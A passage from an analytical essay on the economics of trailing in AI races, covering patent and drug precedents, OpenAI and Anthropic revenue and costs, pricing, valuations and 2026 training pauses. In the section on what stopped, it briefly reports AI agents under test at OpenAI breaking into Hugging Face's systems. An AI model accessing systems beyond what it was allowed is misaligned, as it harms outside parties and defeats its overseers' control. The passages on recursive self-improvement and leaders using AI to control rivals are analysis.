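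IPWatchdog's *How Patent Races Impact Innovation* (2020) explains that two companies can file for the same invention without knowing it, because the patent office keeps applications secret for a while. Thompson and Kuhn report that such races are common, particularly in information technology. To find the effect of winning, they used a regression-discontinuity approach, which compares cases just on either side of a cut-off, in this case firms that narrowly won and firms that narrowly lost. Their method resembles Hill and Stein's.

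Thompson told MIT Sloan that winning leads a firm to do 14 percent more follow-on research, and that losers are almost three times as likely to abandon the invention. Losers that continue may have to find another technical way of achieving the same function. The two figures don't measure how much second place is worth. Abandonment could also be uncommon even among losers. If 5 percent of winners dropped an invention, for example, just under 15 percent of losers would.

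The comparison with science suggests that second place earns little when the winner can legally keep the loser out of the market. A second paper on a protein can still appear in a journal, whereas a firm without the patent may be unable to sell what it made. AI developers are usually closer to the scientists, because reaching a capability first rarely gives a company the right to stop others from selling a model that can do the same thing.

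### Medicines that overtook the first of their kind

Medicines fall between those two cases. A patent protects a company's own molecule, but rivals can develop different molecules that treat the same illness. The rivals have to pay for their own clinical trials, so their sales are a second prize that they earn.

In medicines, later entrants have sometimes earned more than the first. Cimetidine, the first of the ulcer medicines called H2 blockers, went on sale in the 1970s. Ranitidine followed a few years later and outsold it. Lovastatin became the first statin on the American market in 1987. Atorvastatin, the fifth, arrived about ten years later and became the world's best-selling medicine.

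These cases show that a later product can outsell an earlier one. A company that starts second may be trying to lead the market, so calling its revenue a second prize would understate what it hopes to win. But these cases are famous because the follower won, so they don't show what an average follower earns.

### Revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic

The order of companies in frontier AI has already changed once. In 2025, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, earned almost three times as much as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was well ahead.

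| Company and period | Revenue | Operating loss | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.07 billion | $20.92 billion | Leaked audited statement |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.59 billion | $8.06 billion | Stock-market filing |
| OpenAI, July to September 2026 | About $10 billion | $10.9 billion | Unnamed sources |
| Anthropic, July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | $0.57 billion | Stock-market filing |

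The operating loss is the amount by which running costs, including research, exceed revenue. According to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, the journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's 2025 accounts public and the Financial Times verified them. The equivalent figures for Anthropic are in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, which draws on the company's filing.

Anthropic had to publish its finances to sell shares to the public in November 2026. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is a late version of the required filing. OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027, so its recent figures come from people who saw or heard what it told investors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* attributes the $10 billion revenue figure to one such person.

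OpenAI therefore earned about 59 percent as much as Anthropic in that quarter. In the previous quarter, when Anthropic took in $11.56 billion and OpenAI about $6.7 billion, the proportion was 58 percent. The proportion barely changed, but the gap grew from about $4.9 billion to $7 billion. This is the pattern from the first section, in which a growing market improves second place but widens the reward gap, although the companies' revenue is not the same as their payoff.

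The Straits Times also warns that the two companies have historically calculated revenue differently. Anthropic includes in its revenue the cut that cloud companies take for reselling its models, and records that cut as a marketing expense. A company that excluded such cuts would report less revenue for the same sales.

Press reports often give annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year. In late September, Mills (2026) cited unnamed sources in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*. A December Wall Street Journal report, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, also cited unnamed sources. It put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $50 billion at the end of November and said the figure had been about the same two months earlier.

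The lower figure fits the quarterly revenue better. If OpenAI's sales grew steadily by 50 percent a quarter, it took in about $3.8 billion in September, or $45 billion at an annual rate. The same calculation gives about $77 billion for Anthropic. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* notes that Anthropic's updated filing gave no October revenue, so there is no equally recent figure to compare with OpenAI's $50 billion.

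### The cost of earning it

AI companies pay for computing power to train new models and to run finished models for customers (inference). The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* separates the two costs for the first half of 2026, partly by estimate.

| Anthropic, January to June 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.29 billion |
| Cost of serving customers | $2.38 billion |
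| Revenue left after serving costs | 85% |
| Revenue left after serving costs, partner fees and marketing | 66% |
| Computing for training, research and internal use | At least $5.93 billion |

Serving customers is very profitable, then, but the company had an operating loss of $693 million in those six months because it was also preparing its next models. If it had spent nothing on computing for training, research and internal use, it would have made an operating profit of about $5.2 billion. That profit would have lasted only until customers moved to something better, so the company has to win most of its revenue again with each new model.

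Anthropic's computing bill rose to $10 billion in the third quarter. Half of that went on short-term contracts, which the company said cost significantly more than longer ones. The company made an operating loss that quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second.

OpenAI's position is much weaker. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports an operating loss of $10.9 billion for the same quarter, so OpenAI lost $1.09 for every dollar of revenue while Anthropic lost 3 cents. OpenAI had lost $1.50 per dollar in the previous quarter. According to capefearadvisors, close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing. OpenAI received less than that from all its customers combined.

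The largest loss in the news was a poor guide to either company's health. Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, mainly because it had borrowed money through notes that convert into shares. When the shares become more valuable, the company must record a larger debt, although it pays out no cash. A company can therefore report a huge loss because investors think it is winning. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that Anthropic's operations generated $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of the year.

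Future bills are much larger. Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that $69.8 billion of this is due within 12 months, about as much as the company would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. Anthropic can pay that amount, since it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments in September and raised another $107.3 billion in November. OpenAI has committed to spend around $750 billion by the end of the decade and says it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet. If spread evenly over four years, its commitments would cost almost four times its current annualised revenue each year.

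Anthropic says it must pay for much of this capacity even if it doesn't use it. A company with such contracts saves less by dropping out. In the first section's example, a company stayed out of a race to avoid committing 30. If it had already signed for the 30, it would do better to compete.

### Income that doesn't depend on having a good model

A trailing developer can also earn money by selling computing power. *Anthropic's S-1*, from the share-trading platform Augment, describes a reported contract under which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for computing power from xAI, the AI developer owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX. That is $15 billion a year, more than OpenAI's total revenue in 2025. SpaceX disclosed the contract in a filing before its share sale in June.

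This income is more like a consolation payment than an earned second prize, because xAI has to own the data centre but doesn't have to build a competitive model to collect the rent. xAI can't train its own models on computers it rents to Anthropic, so it gives up rent for every month it uses them to race. The contract therefore makes it cheaper for xAI to fall behind, and it also gives a leader more computing capacity.

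Google and Amazon gain from a rival's success in another way. Both compete with Anthropic for customers, but The Tech Portal reports that each owned a stake in it worth more than $100 billion at the price of Anthropic's share sale. They keep those stakes however badly their own models do. Suppose a company owns a tenth of its rival, and a market is worth 100 to whichever of them wins it. If the rival wins, the company still gains 10, so winning is worth only 90 more than losing. The stake slightly reduces the company's incentive to win, as a promise to share the prize would.

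Google and Amazon also sell computing to Anthropic. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each run online marketplaces, which together handle nearly half of Anthropic's revenue. Their accounts combine this business with advertising, shopping and software, so their total profits are a poor measure of what their own models earn.

### When a trailing model can charge anything

A trailing developer that depends on selling access to its model needs customers to prefer that model to the leader's at some price. How much it can charge depends on how far behind it is, what the leader charges, and the free open-weight models that anyone can download and run.

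Suppose a customer has a task that is worth $10 if a model gets it right and nothing otherwise. The leading model succeeds 90 percent of the time and its developer charges $2 per attempt, so the customer gains $7 on average. A second model succeeds 80 percent of the time, so its developer must charge less than $1 per attempt to offer a better deal. Running that model costs the developer $0.30 per attempt. An open-weight model succeeds 70 percent of the time and costs the customer $0.30 per attempt to run, which leaves an average gain of $6.70.

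| Situation | Leader's price | The most the second developer can charge | Left after serving costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | $2.00 | $1.00 | $0.70 |
| The leader cuts its price by 40% | $1.20 | $0.20 | Nothing |
| The open-weight model improves to 78% | $1.50, to keep the customer | $0.50 | $0.20 |
| The second model improves to 88% | $2.00 | $1.80 | $1.50 |

A fall in the leader's price can eliminate the second developer's income while the leader still makes money. Closing most of the gap with the leader more than doubles the second developer's income, even if its model is still second. On routine tasks that both models do equally well, the second developer can charge as much as the leader from the start. A trailing developer's income therefore depends on how many of its customers' tasks are hard enough that the leader's model does them better.

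Prices have fallen quickly. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, costs about 40 percent less per task than Opus 5 because of a lower price and greater efficiency, and that its margins did not suffer. Bloomberg's report in The Straits Times describes aggressive price cuts at OpenAI, and PYMNTS reports that one new OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Terra, costs half as much as two others in its range. These comparisons are between products from the same company. Measuring the price of a fixed capability would require tracking the cheapest model from any company that could do the same work equally well.

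Leads in capability also fade. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an investment research note, puts the half-life of a lead on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, at six to 12 months. Anthropic says it buys computing 12 to 18 months ahead. If PitchBook is right, between an eighth and a half of today's lead will remain when computing bought today arrives. The estimate is an analyst's judgement and covers only test scores, so it may not apply to the work customers pay for.

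Sales in 2026 did respond to new models, and revenue seems to follow capability with a delay. OpenAI's sales grew sharply after it released GPT-6 in September, then hardly grew for two months, which people familiar with the matter blamed largely on the poor reception of GPT-6.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes Anthropic's slower third quarter partly to a period when its models were weaker in practical use relative to others. Even so, Anthropic earned $7 billion more than OpenAI in that quarter.

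Part of the delay comes from switching costs. PitchBook argues that customers have built Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into the systems they use to test and release software, and that switching costs don't fade as benchmark leads do. It estimates that the tool has 54 percent of the business market for AI coding. It also says that open-weight models from Meta and DeepSeek have narrowed the gap on benchmarks but lack the same integration and support. Switching costs can protect whichever developer a customer already uses. OpenAI, which has about 100 million paying ChatGPT customers, may benefit from them in second place, as a famous laboratory benefits from its name.

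Many customers don't have to choose one supplier. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay for what they use, so a customer could send difficult work to one company's model and routine work to another's without ending a contract. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports net revenue retention of about 900 percent, so existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. That doesn't show whether they also bought from OpenAI. But both companies grew by nearly half in the same quarter, so neither can have grown mainly by taking the other's sales.

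Anthropic, the leader, has also consistently had too little computing power to meet demand, by its own account. Some of other developers' income may therefore come from customers who would have bought from Anthropic if it had the capacity. A trailing developer could lose that income when the capacity Anthropic has ordered begins to arrive, even if its own model doesn't get worse.

### Payment by the step, or one prize at the end

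Current AI revenue resembles a stage prize, because a company earns it from the models it has now and keeps it no matter who leads later. But the second-place company also earns revenue at each stage, so each new generation of models is more like a small contest with a first prize and an earned second prize. A developer that stops releasing good models soon stops collecting either.

If the race continues this way, a trailing company has a reason to keep competing for the next payment, as in the earlier races with stage prizes. The events of 2025 and 2026 support this view. Anthropic took in 35 percent as much as OpenAI in the first year and overtook it in the second. Several companies can also sell similar products at once.

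The other possibility is that all this may come before one much larger prize. An AI system that could do most AI research might help its developer build a better system, which would then do the research even faster. This process is known as recursive self-improvement. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that this is the company's core business plan and that the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve it. If he is right about the plan, Anthropic expects something closer to a final prize, although a company raising money has reasons to make its ambitions sound large.

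Faster research would not by itself leave followers further behind in time. Suppose two developers follow the same path six months apart, and AI doubles the pace of research once it reaches a certain level. After reaching that level, the leader makes a year's worth of ordinary progress in six months. The follower then reaches the same level and speeds up too. The capability gap has doubled, but the follower is still six months behind.

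This holds however steeply progress accelerates, as long as the follower stays on the same path. Steeper acceleration changes how much a leader can do with six months. To turn its lead into a lasting advantage, the leader would have to use that time to stop the follower from continuing on that path. It might win so many customers that the follower could no longer pay for computing, or its AI might become powerful enough to let it control what rivals could do. The case for a final prize depends on one of these happening before the follower catches up.

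Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to its codebase in September, which shows how much programming AI can already take over. But rivals have their own coding tools, so the figure doesn't show that Anthropic's research is accelerating faster than theirs. PitchBook's estimate that leads fade within a year suggests that no company is pulling away. However, the estimate describes a period in which people still direct most of the research, so it can't rule out that leads will last longer once AI directs it.

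A leader might also stay ahead by using its larger revenue to buy more computing and train better models, which then attract more revenue. OpenAI's larger revenue in 2025 did not keep it in front, which suggests that this cycle is weak so far. Investors also lent and gave money to both companies, so the one with fewer customers could still afford to compete.

### What investors are paying for

Those investors may not be interested in the profits of a permanent runner-up. OpenAI's latest funding round valued it at $1.25 trillion. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting shares that employees and others could still claim, when it sold shares at $83 each. So OpenAI was worth 83 percent as much as Anthropic, although it had 59 percent of Anthropic's revenue and far larger losses.

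At those prices, investors were paying about 31 times OpenAI's annualized third-quarter revenue and 22 times Anthropic's. Most of that gap closed on Anthropic's first day of trading, when its shares opened at $111.50. This valued the company at around $2 trillion, or about 29 times revenue. The earlier gap is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI's buyers were paying for a chance of regaining first place.

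Current finances do affect these valuations. Some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week of seeing financial details, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). Gavin Ezekowitz, an investor, told Moran (*Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, 2026) that many people expected the company to get "a large slice of the opportunity", which suggests a market with room for others.

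A valuation alone isn't enough to determine which kind of race investors expect, because two groups of investors could value a second-place company at $1.25 trillion for quite different reasons.

| What investors believe | Value of ending up first | Value of ending up second | Chance of ending up first | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company will dominate | $5 trillion | $0.5 trillion | 1 in 6 | $1.25 trillion |
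| The market will be shared | $2 trillion | $1 trillion | 1 in 4 | $1.25 trillion |

The reward gap is $4.5 trillion in the first case and $1 trillion in the second. By the lottery formula, rivals who held the first belief would spend 4.5 times as much on the race as rivals who held the second, even though the share price would be the same.

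## What trailing AI companies did, including when leaders slowed

Trailing companies' actions are better evidence than any valuation of whether they expect a reward for second place, because a company that expects none should stop competing once it has little hope of coming first. In 2026 the leading companies also slowed parts of their work, which might have shown how rivals respond.

Which company was trailing depended on the measure. By the second quarter of 2026, OpenAI had less revenue than Anthropic, but it was preparing a model, Astra, whose hacking abilities were so strong that OpenAI delayed its release.

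### Who paid for the chase

Meta can fund AI research from its advertising income even if nobody buys its models. In June 2025 it spent $14.3 billion on just under half of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive to lead its AI work. That September Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, said misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but he saw a greater risk in being too slow. A company content with a profitable second place would have little reason to risk that much money.

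Other developers depend on investors. The French company Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, most of it from ASML, which makes machines that print computer chips. Elon Musk's xAI raised $20 billion in one round to speed up its AI development, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Anthropic also pays xAI rent for computing power.

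In China, Alibaba said in February 2025 that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on computing and AI over three years. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund that paid for its early models. The state also plays a role. Chhabra (2025), who works on national security policy at Anthropic, told the US Senate that China was investing heavily in energy, talent and computing, and meaningfully lagged only in computing. He also said that Chinese laboratories stay close partly through distillation, or training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Anthropic competes with these laboratories, so he isn't a neutral source.

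Distillation lets a follower hold second place without paying for some of the research the leader had to fund, but it also makes the follower dependent on the leader. If the leader stops releasing better models, a company that mainly imitates them has nothing new to copy, so it could slow down too.

The Chinese start-up 01.AI stopped competing to build the largest AI models in early 2025. Its founder, Kai-Fu Lee, said it would leave those to bigger companies and concentrate on smaller, cheaper ones. 01.AI had no advertising business to pay for a long period of losses, and it could build products on models that other companies gave away. Both facts made leaving more attractive to 01.AI than to Meta, so Meta's decision to stay is weak evidence about the rewards for second place.

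### What stopped and what carried on

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which said each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research. The same month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed incidents involving its own models.

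Both companies paused some work, mostly in reinforcement learning (RL), the training stage in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. In November, Anthropic announced a delay to pretraining, the earlier and more expensive stage that gives a model its basic abilities.

| Company and period | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July to August | RL on its latest models meant for release, for two weeks; its largest planned RL run, until 28 August | Smaller training runs and tests, other research, customer products |
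| Anthropic, August | Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models; higher-risk RL tasks, for several weeks | Lower-risk training |
| Anthropic, November to January | Pretraining of its next frontier model, for at least six weeks; general release of some advanced models | Smaller research projects, sales of existing models |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) give the details of OpenAI's pause. On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had restarted the large run but was still holding back some small experiments, and that it planned to make Astra available soon. It paused training again in late September and shelved another model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

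Anthropic had also slowed some work before the July incidents. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company stopped changing its RL tasks for about a month in April and found problems in more than a tenth of them. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. So this slowdown affected the part of the business that attracts customers, which the later training pauses mostly didn't affect.

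The time lost to the pauses mattered more than the money spent. Experts told Fortune that OpenAI probably spent $4 million to $15 million on computing to investigate the break-in, a tiny amount compared with its other expenses. OpenAI referred to great cost and delays to frontier research. Its new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing needed for the work it monitors. With a fixed supply of computing, OpenAI could do about 17 percent less of that work for as long as the monitoring continued.

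These events don't show how a rival reacts when one company slows alone, because OpenAI and Anthropic paused at about the same time, each after its own incident. Neither had agreed to wait for the other, but each had less reason to fear that the other was racing ahead.

### Agreement in public, releases on schedule

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace across the industry. As Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, explained it, pacing would not mean halting training or technical progress. Companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders would check that they had. He proposed three steps:

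- Each company gives independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators, since the other steps need other companies or governments to act.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry should pace the frontier and promised evaluators the same access. That promise allowed outsiders to watch OpenAI's work but didn't set a pace for it. Musk wrote "Dario is right" without committing xAI to anything. IBTimes Australia's *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* points out that Anthropic was a major customer of Musk's data centres, so he had a commercial interest in its success.

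A common slowdown would have suited Anthropic commercially as well. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race at the time. If every company slows by the same amount, the leader keeps its position at lower cost. A trailing company would do better if only the leader slowed. OpenAI was second in revenue, so its support for a common slowdown is more surprising than Anthropic's, although the Hugging Face break-in gave OpenAI its own reasons to look careful.

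Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after the essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an account openly hostile to Amodei's proposals. A model released in November has usually been in training for months, so a company can release models while arguing for a slower pace, as Anthropic did. Google's releases in the same weeks therefore don't necessarily show that it refused to slow down.

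### Six weeks in November

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January to improve security and alignment (getting a model to behave as people intend). He said no incident had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety work.

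Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because only a few months usually separate the leading American developers, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. But WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had just estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if the delay stopped all progress for six weeks, a year at the doubled pace would still bring about 77 percent more progress than a year at the old one. The actual loss should be less than six weeks of progress, since Anthropic's smaller research projects continued.

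The commercial cost of launching a model late depends on whether rivals are late too. Willison (2026) quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who argues that developers recover much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up. Suppose a model would be the best available for 26 weeks, until a rival's next release. If the developer launches six weeks late and the rival launches on time, that lead shrinks to 20 weeks, a loss of 23 percent. If the rival also launches six weeks late, the lead is still 26 weeks.

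Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, but Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* gives two reasons to doubt that this shows investors didn't expect the delay to hurt the company much. Anthropic had already told investors in October that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month. The shares were also joining several global indexes that day, which forced index funds to buy them. Tech Trenches adds that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, so outsiders can't confirm how long the delay is.

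Anthropic also began an experiment in waiting 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research on more capable successors, with safety work exempt. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers this hopelessly small. He imagines six more generations of models before AI reaches a critical level, which the 14-day waits would delay by only 12 weeks. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, which would add about 12 to 18 months over six generations. Anthropic was thus willing to wait much longer if its rivals had to wait too.

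Hours after the announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Proposing rules is again different from slowing down unilaterally.

### A significant lead as the price of a pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes the safeguards the company intends to have as its models become more capable. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to pausing training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) recounts that Anthropic had already withdrawn this commitment in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause for lack of safeguards if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic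 argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

Suppose a company needs three months to make a model safe, and its rival skips that work. A company with a five-month lead can take the time and still be two months ahead, but one with a one-month lead ends up two months behind, and the rival reaches the dangerous capability first.

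This gives a trailing company influence over the leader even if it never overtakes. A second prize that keeps the company in the race also keeps it close, and Anthropic is released from pausing when a rival is close. In most of the models of AI races, a better reward for second place slowed the leader. Here it could have the opposite effect, by leaving the leader with too small a lead to pause.

Like Tan's saviour premium, the policy's argument gives a company that distrusts its rivals' safety work a reason to stay ahead even if second place pays as much as first.

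Leading may also bring influence. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a careful company can get others to copy its safety practices, and that this works better when the company is ahead, though he concedes that it works to some extent from behind. Mowshowitz (2026) takes that concession in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* as a reason to doubt Anthropic's strategy, since a company could spread good practices from second place without speeding up the whole field. If Amodei is right that leaders have more influence, the gap between first- and second-place rewards is wider than revenue alone would suggest.

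Anthropic has sometimes delayed releases when the policy didn't require it. In October Amodei said that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably lost much of a lead of several months. In Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he said that delaying the first Claude had also had real commercial consequences. In both cases he was describing his own company's sacrifices. Anthropic was also short of computing power in 2026, so it may not have been able to sell Mythos widely anyway. Still, the episodes suggest that a company without a lead can choose a short delay even though it has no obligation to pause.

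### Three reasons to carry on

A trailing company may keep going because second place pays, because it still hopes to be first, or because it had nearly finished its next model. Outsiders may be unable to tell these reasons apart.

Suppose two companies each spend 10 a year on staying in the race. One has no chance of coming first but earns 12 from customers. The other earns only 3 from customers but has a 10 percent chance of coming first and earning another 90, so it also expects 12. Both stay, and they would behave differently only if their circumstances changed.

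| What changes | The company that lives on second place expects | The company that hopes for first expects |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12, so it stays | 12, so it stays |
| A price war halves sales in second place | 6, so it quits | 10.5, so it stays |
| The leader moves out of reach | 12, so it stays | 3, so it quits |
| The leader pauses, which raises the hopeful company's chance to 15 percent | 12, so it has no new reason to hurry | 16.5, so it may spend more |

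A company that has already spent the 10 on a nearly finished model will release it if doing so earns 3, even if it has decided never to train another. Its decision about the next training run would show whether it is still competing.

The best evidence would be when companies approved their largest training runs, and whether they expanded or cut those plans after a leader paused or prices fell. Evaluators working inside several companies could collect those dates. Comparing developers that depend on sales with those that have a wealthy parent company would also help, because a fall in second-place income should affect the first group much sooner.

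The events of 2026 allow only a partial judgement. OpenAI was losing more than a dollar for every dollar of revenue, so its current income from second place can't by itself explain why it continued. It must have expected either that second place would become much more profitable or that it had a real chance of regaining the lead, and its investors' valuation is consistent with both. OpenAI's pauses are also evidence against the simple view that a company behind in revenue will race whatever the danger. Google's releases are consistent with all three explanations, and under any of them its advertising income means it could continue for years.

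A few months is too short to learn more. If Anthropic's rivals buy computing power as far ahead as it does, much of what they did in the autumn of 2026 followed from decisions made in 2025. Companies were also cutting prices, dealing with security incidents and, in Anthropic's case, selling shares to the public in those months, and any of these could have changed their plans. A rival that responded to Anthropic's November announcement by starting a larger training run would probably have nothing to release from it until well into 2027.
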